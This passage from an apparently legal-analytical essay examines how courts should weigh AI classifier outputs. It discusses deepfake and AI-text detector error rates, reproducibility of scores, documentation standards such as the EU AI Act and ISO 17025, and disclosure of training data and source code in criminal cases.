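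A classifier's error rate can change with the group it is tested on. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven programs that detect AI-written text on essays that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The programs made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, but on average they wrongly flagged about 61 percent of essays written for an English test by non-native speakers. A tribunal given only the average error rate for both groups combined would have overestimated the rate for the eighth-graders and underestimated it for the non-native speakers.

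Image quality can also make a detector less accurate. Maura Grossman, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, co-directs a Canadian project to build a detector of AI-generated evidence for courts. In The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (2026), she explains that social media sites compress images and usually strip out the metadata, the hidden details about how and when someone made the file. Emailing the file from person to person changes it further, and the original has probably disappeared by the time of a lawsuit three years later. Compression may erase the fine traces in the pixels that a detector relies on, or the detector may mistake the effects of compression for signs of forgery.

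A good validation study therefore tests damaged files separately. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025) describes a blind test of synthetic-speech detectors on 21,000 audio samples, about 90 hours, from 21 real sources and 17 speech generators. The organisers set separate tasks for raw synthetic speech, compressed or resampled speech, and speech altered to evade detection. A court with a recording from a messaging app would want the error rate for compressed speech, which a single figure for all three tasks would not provide.

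A published error rate also stops applying if the operator moves the threshold. In the worked example, raising the threshold might reduce the detection rate from 90 to 60 percent and the false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. The likelihood ratio would rise to 6,000, but the detector would miss four times as many illegal files. Lowering the original threshold instead might give a detection rate of 97 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, for a ratio of 97. A sales brochure could list the 97 percent detection rate alongside the 0.01 percent false positive rate, although no single threshold achieves both. An opponent should ask for both rates at the threshold the operator used.

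In its note to draft Rule 707, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also mentions "function creep", meaning the use of a system for purposes its makers did not intend. A company may have built a detector to choose which uploads a reviewer sees first, and a precision of 8 percent is acceptable for that job. A prosecutor who offers the detector's flag in place of a missing picture is using it for a different purpose.

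### Detectors of synthetic images

Grossman's team has built a system in which several algorithms vote on whether an item is AI-generated. By October 2026, nearly halfway through the two-year project, she had tried it twice on real-life material. According to The Canadian Press, the algorithms did not agree enough to be helpful either time.

Two attempts are far too few to estimate an error rate. Declining to answer is better than guessing, but a tool's reported accuracy depends on how the study counts the cases the tool leaves undecided. If a tool answers only 20 of 100 questions and gets 18 right, its developer can claim 90 percent accuracy, while a judge who needs an answer will get a correct one only 18 percent of the time.

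The project has also published a test of four existing detectors, which gives some idea of why the task is hard. In *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence in the Court System*, McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues collected 720 authentic images and 785 that they had manipulated or fabricated. The images resemble surveillance footage, dashcam stills and ordinary photographs. Some of the edits change the weather or lighting, while others add a person, remove a road sign or create damage to a car. The researchers used each detector at the threshold its makers had set. Dividing the rate at which a detector flagged altered or fabricated images by the rate at which it flagged authentic ones gives the likelihood ratio of a flag.

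| Detector | Manipulated images found | Authentic images wrongly flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 46.9% | 22.4% | 2.1 |
| UnivFD | 33.6% | 16.8% | 2.0 |
| DRCT | 23.8% | 14.1% | 1.7 |
| CNNSpot | 0.3% | 0.3% | about 1 |

A flag from CNNSpot at its standard threshold is no evidence of manipulation, because the program flags authentic and manipulated images equally often. A flag from D3, the best of the four, is not much better. Of the images D3 flagged, 70 percent were manipulated, but so were more than half of all the images in the collection. If only 1 in 20 exhibits were manipulated, about 10 percent of D3's flags would be right.

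D3's results also vary with the type of image. McConvey and colleagues measured how often the program gives a manipulated image a higher score than an authentic one, where 50 percent would be guessing. The rate was 78 percent for ordinary photographs but only 55 percent for dashcam stills. The program also gave very low scores to images that a person had carefully retouched in Photoshop. The researchers consider it more damaging in court to flag a genuine exhibit than to miss a fake. That depends on the case, since a wrong flag could discredit an alibi and a missed fake could lead to a conviction.

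Weak detectors matter less if judges start out sceptical of claims that an exhibit is fake. The Canadian Judicial Council advises judges to decide such claims on the rest of the evidence and not on speculation, according to Lee (2026) in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. She cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. In a case like that, a detector flag with a likelihood ratio of 2 should do very little to persuade the court that the footage is fake.

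General-purpose AI models make different errors. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to judge 1,400 images. Of these, 200 were genuine photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as spoiled food and dented cars. The other 1,200 were synthetic counterparts, with six image generators each making one version of every photograph.

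None of the four models wrongly flagged any of the 200 genuine photographs. By the rule of three, each model's false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, fifteen times the rate in the worked example. Pooling the 800 correct results does not lower this limit much, because all four models were tested on the same photographs.

The models' detection rates depended almost entirely on which generator had made the image. Both Gemini models detected every image from Qwen-Image-Plus, but Qwen3-VL detected only 1 percent of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A flag from one of these models is therefore fairly strong evidence that an image is synthetic, but the lack of a flag may not be evidence that it is genuine. GPT-5.1 labeled as genuine all of the real photographs and 98.5 percent of the Gemini-3-Pro-Image fakes. The likelihood ratio of a "genuine" label is 100 ÷ 98.5, or about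 1.02, so the label barely helps a party prove that a photograph is real rather than a fake from that generator.

The models also gave a confidence rating from 1 to 7 with each answer. GPT-5.1 was right 65 percent of the time when its rating was 5, but only 29 percent of the time when it was 7. The mix of images exaggerates how unreliable these ratings are, because six-sevenths of the images were synthetic and the model was usually wrong about those. In a collection with 1 percent synthetic images, the same model's overall accuracy would rise from 42 percent to about 99 percent.

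Tan and colleagues also tested three specialised detectors, including UnivFD, which detected none of the 1,200 synthetic images and wrongly flagged at most 2.5 percent of the genuine ones. In the Canadian test, UnivFD had detected a third of the manipulated images and wrongly flagged 16.8 percent of the authentic ones. The two teams used different images and perhaps different thresholds. Both sets of figures are from 2026, and a lawyer could honestly cite either as UnivFD's error rate.

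Running several detectors helps less if they make the same mistakes. All four general-purpose models missed 39 percent of the synthetic images, compared with the roughly 10 percent they would all have missed if their errors had been independent. An expert who multiplied their likelihood ratios would therefore badly overstate the evidence. This matters legally in Scotland, where the prosecution must prove crucial facts with evidence from two independent sources, as *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) notes. A detector that makes the same mistakes as the first should not count as the second source.

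People are an unreliable check on these programs. In the same study, 136 members of the public wrongly rejected 36 percent of the genuine photographs and accepted 35 percent of the synthetic ones. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a larger study, in which 1,783 adults did slightly worse than chance at telling authentic images, video, audio and text from AI-generated items. The participants included judges and lawyers, and legal training did not help. The abstract recommends that courts use technical screening routinely but let no single tool decide the question. The Canadian project likewise intends its tool to "support — not supplant — human judgment", according to CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content*.

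### AI-text detectors in university discipline

Universities have relied on classifiers more openly than criminal courts have. Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University, challenged a finding of misconduct after Turnitin's detection software rated his essay 100 percent AI-generated. A New York court overturned the finding in January 2026, according to DoNews' *美学生因AI检测误判胜诉，高校反思工具可靠性* (2026), a short, automatically generated Chinese news item. The court reportedly faulted the university for denying him the appeal he was entitled to under its own procedures and for relying too heavily on Turnitin.

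Newby had submitted results from several other detectors that rated the essay 0 percent AI-generated. Those results are a good reason to doubt Turnitin's, but they do not prove that he wrote the essay. A student can try many detectors and submit only the favourable results, and some detectors may miss most AI-written text. Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text that the software attributes to AI, so "100 percent" does not mean that the software is certain.

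The decision has limited value as a precedent for criminal trials. When a student challenges university discipline, a New York court generally asks whether the university followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its decision. The court does not apply *Frye* or decide what a jury may hear.

The result can be different when a school has other evidence. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal magistrate judge in Massachusetts refused to order a high school to raise the grade of a student it had disciplined for using AI. Software had flagged his history project, but the teacher also found that he had spent about 52 minutes in the document, far less than his classmates, and had cited books that do not exist. The school could use the software's result as a reason to investigate and defend its decision with the other evidence.

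Base rates matter too. When Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, it noted that students had submitted 75,000 papers the year before. At Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them if students had written them all unaided. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their Turnitin contracts. Those contracts also cover plagiarism checking, so the decisions are weak evidence of how accurate the AI detector is.

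### Whether a low error rate can replace an explanation

Under the note to draft Rule 707, a low error rate in validation studies can sometimes make up for a missing explanation. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, some commenters went further and suggested that AI might one day be "self-validating", which would make an expert unnecessary.

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist there, oppose this approach in *The Right to a Glass Box*. They want the prosecution to use "glass box" systems, whose reasoning a person can follow, unless the prosecution can justify a black box. Their argument depends on the claim that interpretable systems can be just as accurate as opaque ones. Courts and officials often assume otherwise, and so believe that demanding an explanation would mean accepting more errors. Garrett and Rudin say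 that in criminal justice, where data is often poor, interpretable systems may be more accurate because people can find and correct mistakes. If they are right, using a glass box would give the accused a real chance to challenge the evidence at little loss to the prosecution.

Rudin had made the technical case earlier, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). One example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. She also objects to adding an explanation to a black box afterwards, because the explanation comes from a second, simpler model that may not match what the first one did. Similarly, a map of the pixels that most affected an image classifier may show that the network relied on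 the dog in the picture without showing why it classified the dog as a husky.

The best argument for validation is that a clear explanation can still be wrong. Forensic dentists could explain in detail how they matched a bite mark to a suspect's teeth, and courts convicted innocent people on that evidence. PCAST concluded that when an examiner's judgment is subjective, only tests with known answers can establish how often it is right, since nobody can inspect the examiner's mind. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to drug-sniffing dogs in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), holding that a dog's good results in controlled tests can make its alert probable cause for a search. Proof at trial requires more than probable cause.

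But an error rate describes a group of cases, and a defendant may have evidence that his case is unusual. A New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, after the program COMPAS rated him high-risk. He was convinced that an official had entered a wrong answer about him, but he could not show how much it had affected his score because the company kept the formula secret. A study proving that COMPAS was accurate on average would not have helped him. If he had been able to read the formula, he could have corrected the answer and worked out the new score himself.

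COMPAS uses facts with plain meanings, such as age and the number of previous arrests, whereas an image classifier starts from millions of pixel values. Garrett and Rudin's argument is therefore weaker for CSAM detectors than for risk scores or DNA software. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers whose results are explained by similar parts of training images, such as a matching wing from a known bird species. These classifiers were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks on photographs of birds. For a CSAM detector built this way, the explanations would contain parts of illegal images, which the defence usually could not receive.

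Experiments on the disputed picture can partly substitute for interpreting the detector's weights. If an expert suspects that the detector flagged the picture because of a bed in the background, she can cover the bed and run the detector again. A large drop in the score would support the defence. This is a good reason to give the defence access to the program as well as the validation report, since an average error rate doesn't show whether the detector was wrong about a particular picture.

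When the file has disappeared, the judge has only the validation study and cannot check whether its test images resembled the missing one. Without a reviewer's description or other evidence of what the file showed, a low average error rate should not be enough to admit the score. The case for admitting it is weaker still if the developer measured that rate on lawful substitute images.

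## Repeating a result and documenting how it was made

If the flagged file still exists, a defence expert can run it through the detector again. The same score would confirm that the police reported the output correctly, but the detector could have made the same mistake twice. A slightly different score would not necessarily discredit the detector, since the difference may come from using another computer.

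### Four ways to check a score

Suppose a detector gave a picture a score of 0.83. An expert could check that result in four ways:

1. She runs the same detector on the same file and gets 0.83 again. This is repeatability.
2. She rebuilds the detector from the developer's records, using the same training images, code and settings, and gets about the same score.
3. A separate team reaches the same finding with its own images or its own detector. This is replicability.
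4. She finds out what the picture really shows, for instance by looking at it, and the detector was right.

People use the word "reproducible" for any of the first three. Computer scientists often mean that the same code and data give the same result, while laboratory scientists usually mean that different laboratories get consistent results. A lawyer who reads that a result is "reproducible" should ask what the writer did.

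A result can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. The early Polish detector wrongly flagged pictures of food. If it gave a photograph of a family dinner a score of 0.91, it could repeat that mistake every time it was run. A second run may reveal a mistyped score or an altered log, but it provides no new evidence about the picture.

Rebuilding a detector is harder than rerunning it. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the images, so two training runs on the same images produce different weights. The rebuilt detector should have similar error rates but may classify some individual pictures differently from the original. Rebuilding also requires complete records. The Polish team started from ImageNet weights, so somebody who had every hotline image but not those weights could not rebuild its detector. Rebuilding a CSAM detector would normally require the illegal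 images too.

Replication gives a court more independent evidence, but it can fail even when no software has malfunctioned. In a New York murder case against Oral Hillary, TrueAllele's analysis of DNA from under the victim's fingernails was inconclusive, while a rival program, STRmix, linked Hillary to the sample. Running either program again would not have shown which result to believe. The judge excluded the STRmix result in 2016 because the state laboratory had not done its own validation of the program.

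### Why a second run can differ

A detector processes a file in several steps before flagging it, and the result can change at each step. It first turns the file into a grid of pixels and shrinks the grid to the size the network takes, often 224 by 224. If the file is a 12-megapixel phone photograph, each pixel in the smaller grid stands for about 240 original pixels. One program may average all of them, while another uses only the four nearest to a single point, so two computers with identical weights can give the network different numbers. With a video, the programs may also pick different frames.

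The weights may have changed as well. Retraining a detector to stop it flagging food also changes its scores for pictures without food. The product may keep the same name, so saying "we used the same detector" is not enough to show that the police and the expert used the same version.

Two computers may do the arithmetic differently even with the same weights and pixels. Computers round most fractions, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a network may do over a billion additions for one picture, and different processors divide up the work differently.

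*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that the same program running the same image-recognition network produced as many as 26 different sets of outputs on 75 computers with x86 processors, the kind found in most PCs. The computers fell into groups whose outputs matched to the last bit, and the groups corresponded to the calculation instructions that each processor supported.

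These differences are usually tiny. The standard 32-bit format stores 23 binary digits after the leading one, and researchers measure the difference between two scores by counting how many of these digits match before the first mismatch. If two scores just above 0.5 match in the first 15, they differ by less than 0.00002. A difference that small rarely changes a label, although researchers have deliberately constructed images that get different labels on different processors. A developer can avoid the problem by converting the network to whole-number arithmetic, because a computer can add whole numbers exactly in any order. But the conversion changes the scores slightly, so the developer should retest the detector afterward.

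Batching can have a similar effect. A graphics processor scores many pictures at once, and the software may arrange the additions differently for a batch of 64 than for a single picture. If the police ran the disputed picture among 10,000 others, an expert who runs it alone has not exactly repeated what they did.

General-purpose AI models are more sensitive to differences in set-up, because they write an answer one piece at a time and changing one word can alter everything after it. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked the same language model on three set-ups whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The model's internal scores differed on all three, and its predicted next word changed on one. Many services also choose words partly at random unless the operator switches this off. An expert who asks such a model whether a photograph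 is genuine should therefore ask many times and report all the answers.

### A score of 0.501

Finally, the program compares the score with the threshold. Suppose the police ran a picture in March and two experts later tried to repeat the result:

| Run | Score | Threshold | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, in March | 0.501 | 0.500 | Yes |
| First expert, with a different resizing program | 0.499 | 0.500 | No |
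| Second expert, after the vendor raised the threshold | 0.501 | 0.550 | No |

The second expert got exactly the same score as the police, but if both experts reported only "not flagged", the court might think that neither had reproduced the police result. The first expert's score fell by 0.002, a hundred times more than the rounding drift in the example above, so she should look for a difference in resizing or version before attributing the change to the processor. She should also check the number format. Some programs save time by using bfloat16, a 16-bit format with no number between 0.5 and about 0.504, so a program that stored its scores that way could not record 0.501.

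A picture whose score falls from 0.501 to 0.499 changes from "flagged" to "not flagged", although it is almost as suspicious as before. A court that knows both scores can see that the picture was borderline from the start. Rounding to two decimal places hides the difference, because both scores become 0.50.

Small changes in scores between runs matter more when a court relies on a count. If a detector flags 603 files on a drive and ten of them score between 0.500 and 0.505, a second run might flag only 598, which is below the 600 at which the top tier of the US sentencing guidelines begins. An examiner should look at the borderline files herself instead of relying on whichever run the prosecution chose.

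### What to keep

To repeat a result later, an examiner needs:

- the original file and its cryptographic hash (not a perceptual one)
- the model version, preferably identified by a hash of the weights file
- the settings for resizing the image and for choosing video frames
- the versions of the supporting software, the type of processor, the number format and the batch size
- the threshold, and a note of who set it and when
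- the raw score for every category, with all its digits
- logs of when the program ran, who started it, any errors, and what a reviewer did with the result

The hash shows that the expert has the same picture file as the police, but nobody can recreate the picture from the hash. If the file is lost, nobody can run the detector on it again, though the other records help a judge find out which detector produced the score and how well that version performed in testing.

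Keeping all the digits of the scores can also help an analyst who has the model work out what kind of computer produced them. If a log names one machine but the last digits fit only another, someone should explain the discrepancy. A log that contains only the label "explicit" doesn't allow this check. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, a 2021 paper on tracing how a network produced its output, notes that small deviations probably disappear when a program turns scores into a label.

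Logs may also leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion about who should do what, or from poor human oversight. A log might record that a reviewer confirmed a flag at 10:42 without recording whether she opened the file. In the American cases on private searches, whether she opened it can determine if the police needed a warrant.

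### When the vendor changes or retires the model

Many customers use a hosted detector, which means they send files to the vendor's servers and get scores back without ever having a copy of the model. The vendor can replace the model's weights between the original run and a rerun, in which case the rerun tests the new version. If the score differs, the expert cannot tell whether the update, the settings or an error in the original log caused the difference. The validation study may describe a version different from both.

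If the vendor retires the model without keeping a copy, the defence also can no longer experiment on the disputed picture or measure how often that version flagged innocent pictures like it. This leaves only the logs and the results of any tests somebody ran while the model existed.

A criminal case can easily outlast the model used in it. In Lowers's case, about six and a half years passed between Google's flags and the appeal ruling. A police force that buys a hosted detector should therefore require the vendor to report the model version with every score and to archive each version until any appeals are over. The archive should include the supporting software, since old weights may not run on a new system.

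### Datasheets and model cards

Two proposals by AI researchers shaped much of today's documentation. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", modelled on the datasheets for electronic components. In one, a dataset's creator explains why and how they collected the data, what it contains, who labelled it, how they cleaned it, what people should and should not use it for, and who maintains it. Users of the early Polish training set could have learned from a datasheet that it held few everyday photographs.

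Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards at about the same time. A model card is a short document that describes a trained model's version, intended uses, training and test data, and known limitations. It should report test results separately for relevant groups and conditions. For a CSAM detector, this could mean giving separate false positive rates for beach photographs, medical images and compressed video, along with the threshold that produced them.

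Both documents help an expert decide what to test, but she cannot use them to repeat a result, because they describe the data and the model without including either. The developers of the data and the model also write these documents, and may leave out a test with embarrassing results.

### Laboratory standards and the English code

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to use suitable methods, validate those they develop or modify, assess uncertainty and monitor the quality of their results. Their records should let somebody repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original. An outside body assesses the laboratory and accredits it for particular activities, so a lawyer should check whether the accreditation covers the classifier or only other work, such as copying data from phones.

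England and Wales have added a statutory code for forensic work in criminal cases. The current version, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), has been in force since October 2, 2025. It applies to police staff as well as private laboratories, and accreditation is the usual way to show compliance. The code covers the analysis of data from digital storage devices, which probably includes using a classifier to sort the pictures on a seized phone. It does not cover speech and audio analysis, so a program that compares a suspect's voice with a recording may fall entirely outside the code.

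Under the code, a laboratory must be able to trace each analytical output to the written method, the instrument, the software version, the operator and the date. It must control which software versions its staff use, although it may keep old ones where the work requires them. These duties are hard to meet with a hosted detector that the vendor can change without notice.

The rules on validation would deal with several of the problems with classifiers. A laboratory has to set its pass marks before testing. If the method fails, staff must either abandon it or amend it and evaluate the study again, and they should consider whether reusing the same test material would tune the method to that material. A similar concern applies to the Polish team's study, which used the same held-back images to choose a design and to measure its accuracy.

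A laboratory that buys commercial software, however widely used, has to validate it or check the vendor's own data against its intended purpose. It must validate the method again when an update could affect the results. It keeps the validation report for 30 years after it last uses the method, in enough detail for competent people to replicate the tests. In its earlier guidance on validation, *Forensic science providers*, the Forensic Science Regulator expects this testing before casework even if the results will be used only as intelligence. That is stricter than the American approach to leads, in which a judge may issue a warrant without seeing any validation study.

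The code also requires a second person to check any important finding that nobody can repeat, or on which another competent examiner might disagree. If the finding rests on the examiner's experience, the second person must check it without seeing the first examiner's answer. If two examiners classify a borderline picture, it would make sense to hide the detector's score from both.

It is less clear how well these rules suit neural networks. In *Using AI in forensic science* (Pugh, 2024), the Regulator at the time asked whether AI in forensic science could be validated at all, and whether expert opinion was becoming partly or entirely a product of AI. Tests with known answers can validate one version of a classifier for a stated purpose, but that validation may not apply to the next version.

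### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires more documentation from the provider, usually the company that develops the system, but only if the system counts as high-risk. Four provisions matter most here:

- Article 10 covers data. The provider must manage how it collects and labels the training, validation and test data, look for gaps and possible biases, and make the data sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.
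- Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and the provider must keep it up to date.
- Article 12 covers logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime.
- Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation. They include the system's version and intended purpose, its design, its accuracy and limitations, datasheets on the origin and labelling of the training data, and signed, dated test reports.

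Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. They must keep logs for at least six months, unless another law requires longer, so a log could be deleted before the defendant has a lawyer. Under the Act's text, Article 12 also requires more detailed logs, but only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a security camera. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises the required details as the time of use, the database searched, the matching data and the people who verified the match.

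Such face searches are in the Act's high-risk category for biometrics. A separate category for law enforcement covers five uses:

- estimating a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- lie detection
- evaluating the reliability of evidence in an investigation or prosecution
- assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending, as long as the assessment does not rely solely on profiling or personality traits
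- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes

CSAM detectors are hard to place on this list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a tool that checks for the police whether a photograph is a deepfake as evaluating the reliability of evidence. They exclude a tool that detects CSAM online and one that sorts it into new material, known material and deepfakes to help the police set priorities, because these tools filter material without judging its reliability. The sorting tool could still be high-risk for another reason, such as estimating who may become a victim.

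Under this distinction, the documentation duties apply to a program that checks whether a photograph is authentic but may not apply to one whose score replaces a missing photograph, even though the second may matter more to the verdict. The Commission also leaves out programs that match the markings on a bullet to a database of weapons, which it regards as a form of file searching.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose the provider intended, and adding a human reviewer does not change its classification. A company that sells its detector only for sorting uploads may therefore have no high-risk duties. If a police force uses the detector for a new purpose on the high-risk list, the force can become responsible for the provider's duties, but it would struggle to write Annex IV documentation for a network it did not train.

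The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an article by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, thinks the section on biometrics could affect services that remove CSAM by comparing it with known images. That seems unlikely for a tool that compares whole files and does not identify people.

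These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, as National Law Review reports. The delay includes law enforcement systems. Until the duties apply, a European defendant may ask for an Annex IV file that the provider has not written.

### What binds a court

These standards mostly bind developers, laboratories and the police. None of them obliges a judge to admit a score or exclude it.

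| Standard | Who has to follow it | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets and model cards | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires them | Evidence of what the developer knew and tested |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratories that need or choose accreditation | Evidence of sound procedures |
| The Regulator's code | People who do the listed forensic work for criminal cases in England and Wales | The court may take a breach into account |
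| AI Act, Articles 10 to 12 and Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2, 2027 | No rule on admissibility |

The English code comes closest to binding a court, because its statute makes it admissible in evidence. A witness, in testimony published by the UK Parliament, described challenges to admissibility as "the route by which forensic science regulation gets into the courtroom". The Crown Prosecution Service's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator’s Code*, however, advises prosecutors not to reject evidence merely because it does not comply with the code, and suggests that the argument will often be about the evidence's weight rather than its admissibility. The statute fits that advice better than the witness's account, since it lets a court consider a breach but does not require the court to exclude the evidence.

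In the United States, a lawyer can use the same documents to argue about reliability under Rule 702, especially the *Daubert* factor on standards. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules would also have judges ask whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, but its draft is not in force. A German court can consider the documentation when it decides how much weight to give a score.

Judges should weigh a missing record by whether the result can still be tested. If the file and the detector still exist, an expert can make up for a poor log by running the detector again and testing it on similar pictures. If the vendor has retired the model and nobody recorded the version, no one can connect the score to a validation study. The proponent then has no error rate to offer for the program that produced the score, and a judge applying Rule 702 would have good reason to exclude it.

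## What the opponent may learn about the training data

The Federal Rules of Evidence do not require a party that offers a classifier's result to disclose the training data. Two rules provide for related disclosures. Rule 705 lets the other side ask an expert, on cross-examination, for the facts or data behind her opinion. Rule 902(13) requires a party that relies on a written certificate to let the other side inspect the certificate and the record it covers. But an expert who has seen only the score can truthfully answer that she never had the training data, and the record a certificate covers would usually be just the log.

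Under draft Rule 707, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules would have judges consider whether the training data is representative, but the committee's note does not tell the proponent to hand over the data. Several commenters wanted more. The New York City Bar Association, for example, asked for changes to the civil and criminal discovery rules that would require a party to disclose both the machine's output and the data behind it.

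The clearest exceptions are in other laws. A 2019 Idaho statute covers pretrial risk assessment tools, which help judges decide whether to release an accused person before trial. It lets the public inspect the data used to build such a tool and stops the builder from using trade secrets to resist discovery. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, but this requirement does not cover a detector that only sorts pictures. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe their training data in a technical file, but they prepare that file for regulators, not defendants.

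### How a judge can order disclosure

In a federal criminal case, the defence usually seeks information about training data under Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. If the defence asks, the prosecution must let it inspect documents, data and objects that the government has or controls and that are material to preparing the defence. A prosecutor who plans to call an expert must also disclose all the expert's opinions and the reasons for them.

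Discovery under Rule 16 can cover investigative software. In *United States v. Budziak* (2012), FBI agents used their own version of a file-sharing program to download illegal files from Max Budziak's computer. He argued that they might have received only fragments of files, or that the program might have overridden his sharing settings. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the trial judge should have granted him discovery on the program, because the distribution charge depended on what it had done.

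Budziak asked about software that the FBI itself ran. A company's training data is harder to get under Rule 16 because the government may never have had it. The defence can try to subpoena the company, but under *United States v. Nixon* (1974) it must identify specific evidence and show that the evidence is relevant and admissible, which is difficult without having seen the data.

The Constitution separately requires the prosecution to disclose evidence that favours the accused and is material to guilt or punishment (*Brady v. Maryland*, 1963), including evidence that would undermine a prosecution witness. Prosecutors also have to find out what the police and others acting for the government know. Suppose the disputed picture is a bath-time photograph, and the police laboratory knew that its detector had been trained on hardly any of those. The prosecution would have a hard time justifying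 withholding that fact. But *Brady* helps the accused much less if only the vendor knew.

Parties to civil lawsuits can usually obtain more information than criminal defendants. They may ask for any unprivileged information relevant to a claim or defence, as long as the burden is proportionate, though a judge can limit who sees a trade secret. A user who sues a company for wrongly reporting him might therefore learn more about its detector than a defendant who faces prison because of the same report.

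A court may exclude evidence if the party offering it will not or cannot make the required disclosure. In *United States v. Michaud*, the FBI had taken over a CSAM website on the anonymity network Tor and used a program to identify its visitors. The judge found that Jay Michaud's lawyers needed the program's full code to prepare his defence. The government refused to provide it for security reasons, so in 2016 the judge excluded the evidence the program had produced. Prosecutors dropped the case the following year.

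A lack of information can also hurt a proponent who has not disobeyed any order. The committee's papers describe *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute in which an expert had checked his damages calculations with Microsoft's Copilot. He could not remember what he had typed or say which sources Copilot had used. The court itself tried Copilot, got a different figure each time, and found no evidence that the program was reliable. A prosecutor who knows nothing about a detector's training data would be in a similar position, although good test results could partly make up for this.

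### The source code in Pickett's case

The leading New Jersey decisions concern source code and information about how the police used a program, rather than training data. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a group of people, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask, but the gun samples were too poor for that method. TrueAllele, the program in Wakefield's case, linked him to the revolver as well.

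The prosecution asked for a *Frye* hearing on TrueAllele, and Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and the records of its development. Perlin said that the code had about 170,000 lines and would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. His company offered to let a defence expert inspect it under supervision, with handwritten notes only and an automatic $1,000,000 penalty for breaking the agreement. The defence refused those terms, and the trial judge denied its request.

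In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. It ordered access to the code and to records of testing, design, bugs and changes, under a protective order limiting what the defence could do with them. The prosecution had offered validation studies, but nobody outside Cybergenetics had checked whether the code implemented the published method correctly. One group that filed a brief also pointed out that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than every study.

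The judges relied on what outside reviewers had found in similar programs. A review of New York City's DNA program, which prosecutors had used in thousands of cases, showed that it did not work as intended. The court also mentioned coding errors in TrueAllele's competitor STRmix. After the ruling, STRmix (2021) complained that some briefs had given incorrect information about its software, so the STRmix example may be weaker than the court assumed.

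Under the decision, a defendant must show a "particularized need" to get the code. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific the request is; how the court could protect the company's secrets; and any other relevant facts.

An order like the one in Pickett's case would reveal less about a neural network. Programmers wrote TrueAllele's method into its code, so a reader can look for mistakes there. A network's code mostly describes its layers and training procedure, and much of it may already be public. Whether a bed in the background raises the score depends on the weights, which came from the training data. To get anything like what Pickett got, a defendant would need the training data or a good description of it. The development records might contain such a description.

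### Face recognition in Arteaga's and Miles's cases

In November 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and hit an employee with his gun. A state intelligence centre ran a still from the security video through face recognition software, found no match, and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the video to the New York City police, where an officer made a new still and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee and the shop's manager each picked his photograph from a set of six.

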